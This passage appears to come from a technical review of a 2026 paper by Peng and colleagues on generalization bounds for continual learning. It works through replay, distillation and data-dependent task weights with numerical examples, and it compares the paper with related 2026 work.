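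However, the full theorem in the paper's appendix does not achieve this. A constant k_G, which limits how fast the predictions change, multiplies the bound outside the logarithm. By the paper's first lemma, k_G grows in proportion to the scale. A new calculation for the bridge uses the constants as printed, with ten tasks, 1,000 examples of each and δ = 0.05. If the weather is calm throughout, the bound is about 60, while always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. If one of the ten tasks is the storm, the bound is about 650, while always predicting zero has an average excess risk of 11. Both bounds are vacuous, although unlike the discrepancy they shrink almost in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

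The problem comes from the choice of grid, which the proof does not fix. Making the grid finer by a factor somewhat larger than k_G moves the constant inside the logarithm. The bound then falls to roughly 0.3 for calm weather and rises only slightly when one task is the storm. The finer grid also raises the required number of stored examples to several thousand per task. The claim about the logarithm is right, but its proof needs this change.

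The logarithm can still become large over a long sequence. If each task stretches the inputs ten times as much as the one before, the last of T tasks stretches them 10^(T−1) times as much as the first. The logarithm then grows in proportion to T, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more tasks.

### Distillation protects only recent tasks

The second theorem covers *knowledge distillation*, which trains the new model to match an earlier version's outputs on stored inputs. Only the current task contributes true labels. Each older task has a quarter of the weight of the task after it, both in the training objective and in the error that the theorem bounds.

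With ten coefficients, noise of variance 1 and ten tasks with 1,000 examples each, the theorem implies the following limits on single tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Task | Share of the weighted error | Limit on its excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 75% | 0.1 |
| One before | 19% | 0.4 |
| Two before | 5% | 1.6 |
| First | 0.0003% | 26,000 |

In calm weather, always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1, so only the limits for the two latest tasks are informative. Replay has a limit of 0.01 for each of the ten tasks.

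The factor of four comes from how the proof bounds the new model's distance from f*. The new model learns from an imperfect older model, so the proof adds the distance between the two models to the older model's distance from f*. For squared errors, the best version of this step multiplies the older model's error by four. Repeating the step for each task would make the bound grow exponentially, but the decreasing weights cancel this growth.

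Peng and colleagues suggest that the theorem partly explains why replay usually works better than distillation in practice. But distillation doesn't always lead to the exponential loss. Suppose the weather stays calm, and the engineer stores all the inputs and gives every task the same weight. Each new rule is then close to a weighted average of the old rule and a fit to the new data. After ten tasks, the result is approximately the average of ten separate fits, with an excess risk of about 0.001, the same as with full replay.

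In *structural regularisation*, the learner stores some vectors that describe the old task and uses them to restrict later changes. Li et al. (2026), in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, find that storing more vectors lowers the excess risk, and that the method can perform comparably to training on both tasks at once.

### Weights chosen from the data

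The third theorem allows the weights in replay to depend on the data, so a learner might, for example, give more weight to tasks on which it does badly. The bound is almost the same as in the first theorem, but the largest weight can be at most 1 + 1/(T·n_t) times the smallest. With ten tasks and 1,000 examples each, that ratio is 1.0001. The weights must therefore be nearly equal, so the theorem doesn't cover methods that substantially reweight the tasks.

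### Is the bound informative where earlier bounds were vacuous?

Peng and colleagues present their bounds as informative where earlier ones are vacuous, using the scaled Gaussians as an example. One objection, which does not come from the literature, is that the two kinds of bound apply to different problems. The 2009 bound by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh assumes no target labels, while the replay theorem requires labels from every task it covers.

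The main theorem and its full version in the appendix both multiply each task's error by that task's weight. If the engineer has no labelled storm records, the storm's weight is zero, so the theorem bounds only the error on calm days.

The logarithmic dependence cannot hold for a learner without storm labels, because the worst-case excess risk in the storm is then s² times that on calm days, whatever method the engineer uses. The earlier comparison of scaled Gaussians showed this.

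With storm labels, the scale is harmless even without transfer, because the excess risk of least squares does not depend on the size of the inputs. The table shows what each data set adds to the other:

| Training data | Excess risk on calm days | Excess risk in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calm-weather records | 0.0101 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 storm records | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

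The storm records reduce the error on calm days a hundredfold, but the calm-day records hardly reduce the error in the storm. The replay theorem captures neither effect because it bounds only the average of the two errors.

The distance disappears from the bound because the tasks share f* and the learner has labels from all of them, not because the inputs are transformed copies. Under those two conditions, the same proof would work if each task's inputs were drawn independently, and Peng and colleagues note that full independence makes the proof much simpler. The transformations allow the theorem to cover one particular kind of dependence between the tasks' data.

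The earlier continual-learning bounds are a fairer comparison, since their learners also see labels from every task at some point. The replay theorem has a clear advantage over the bound by Ye and Bors, which can be vacuous for the same Gaussians even with a balanced memory. But part of this advantage comes from assuming that f* exists and belongs to the class.

### When the labelling rule changes

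If no predictor is right on every task, more data cannot bring the error to zero. Suppose the engineer replays equal numbers of records from before and after the change of units. With unlimited data, the best linear rule for both is about 0.109β, while the correct rules are β for the old units and β/10 for the new ones. Its excess risk is 0.008 in the new units but 0.79 in the old ones, where always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. Replay protects the old task very little because readings are larger in the new units, so the same error in the coefficient adds more to the loss there.

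The changed rule is no longer a problem if the engineer knows how it changed. Peng and colleagues show that their model also covers tasks with different predictors, as long as each predictor equals the previous one applied to inputs transformed in a known, reversible way. Here the engineer would divide the new readings by ten and continue with the old rule. This doesn't help if the transformation is unknown. Some reversible transformation turns any non-zero linear rule into any other, so assuming that such a transformation exists adds no information.

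A larger hypothesis class can also solve the problem. With ten gauges, the units are almost always clear from the size of the readings, so a nonlinear predictor could use β for small readings and β/10 for large ones and be right nearly all the time in both units. This works because the two input distributions are far apart. After the technician reverses every gauge, the distributions are identical, and no predictor can be right on both tasks. A large distance between the inputs can therefore make it easier for tasks to share a predictor, provided the class is rich enough.

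### Limits of the model, and other work in 2026

However, a richer class needs more data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory requires more stored examples of every task than the model has parameters. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert trained a network with 21,840 weights on shuffled digits, with 2,000 images per task. To meet the requirement, they would have needed to store more than 21,840 images per task. The theory therefore does not cover most neural networks in current use.

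The paper also acknowledges that its proof does not extend to tasks whose data depend on each other in arbitrary ways. It suggests mathematical tools for extending the result to transformations with added noise and to a true predictor outside the class, but proves neither extension. The second is harder because the proof requires noise that does not depend on the input, and the error of the best predictor in the class does depend on it.

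No published reply to the paper, or extension of its model, seems to have appeared by December 2026. Other work published that year makes different assumptions:

- Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, study models with more parameters than the data require, for which one set of parameters fits all tasks. For linear models, they prove that fitting a task completely is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified objective. This lets them use results about gradient descent to bound forgetting.
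- Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extend the picture of successive projections from linear models to classification with a family of deep networks. They show that repeated training generally need not converge to a solution for all tasks, even in simple models. Under some regularity conditions it does converge if it starts close enough to one.
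- *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) allows the tasks' distributions to differ in any way, but assumes that their data sets are independent of each other. It studies the gap between training loss and risk, which can be small even if no predictor does well on every task.
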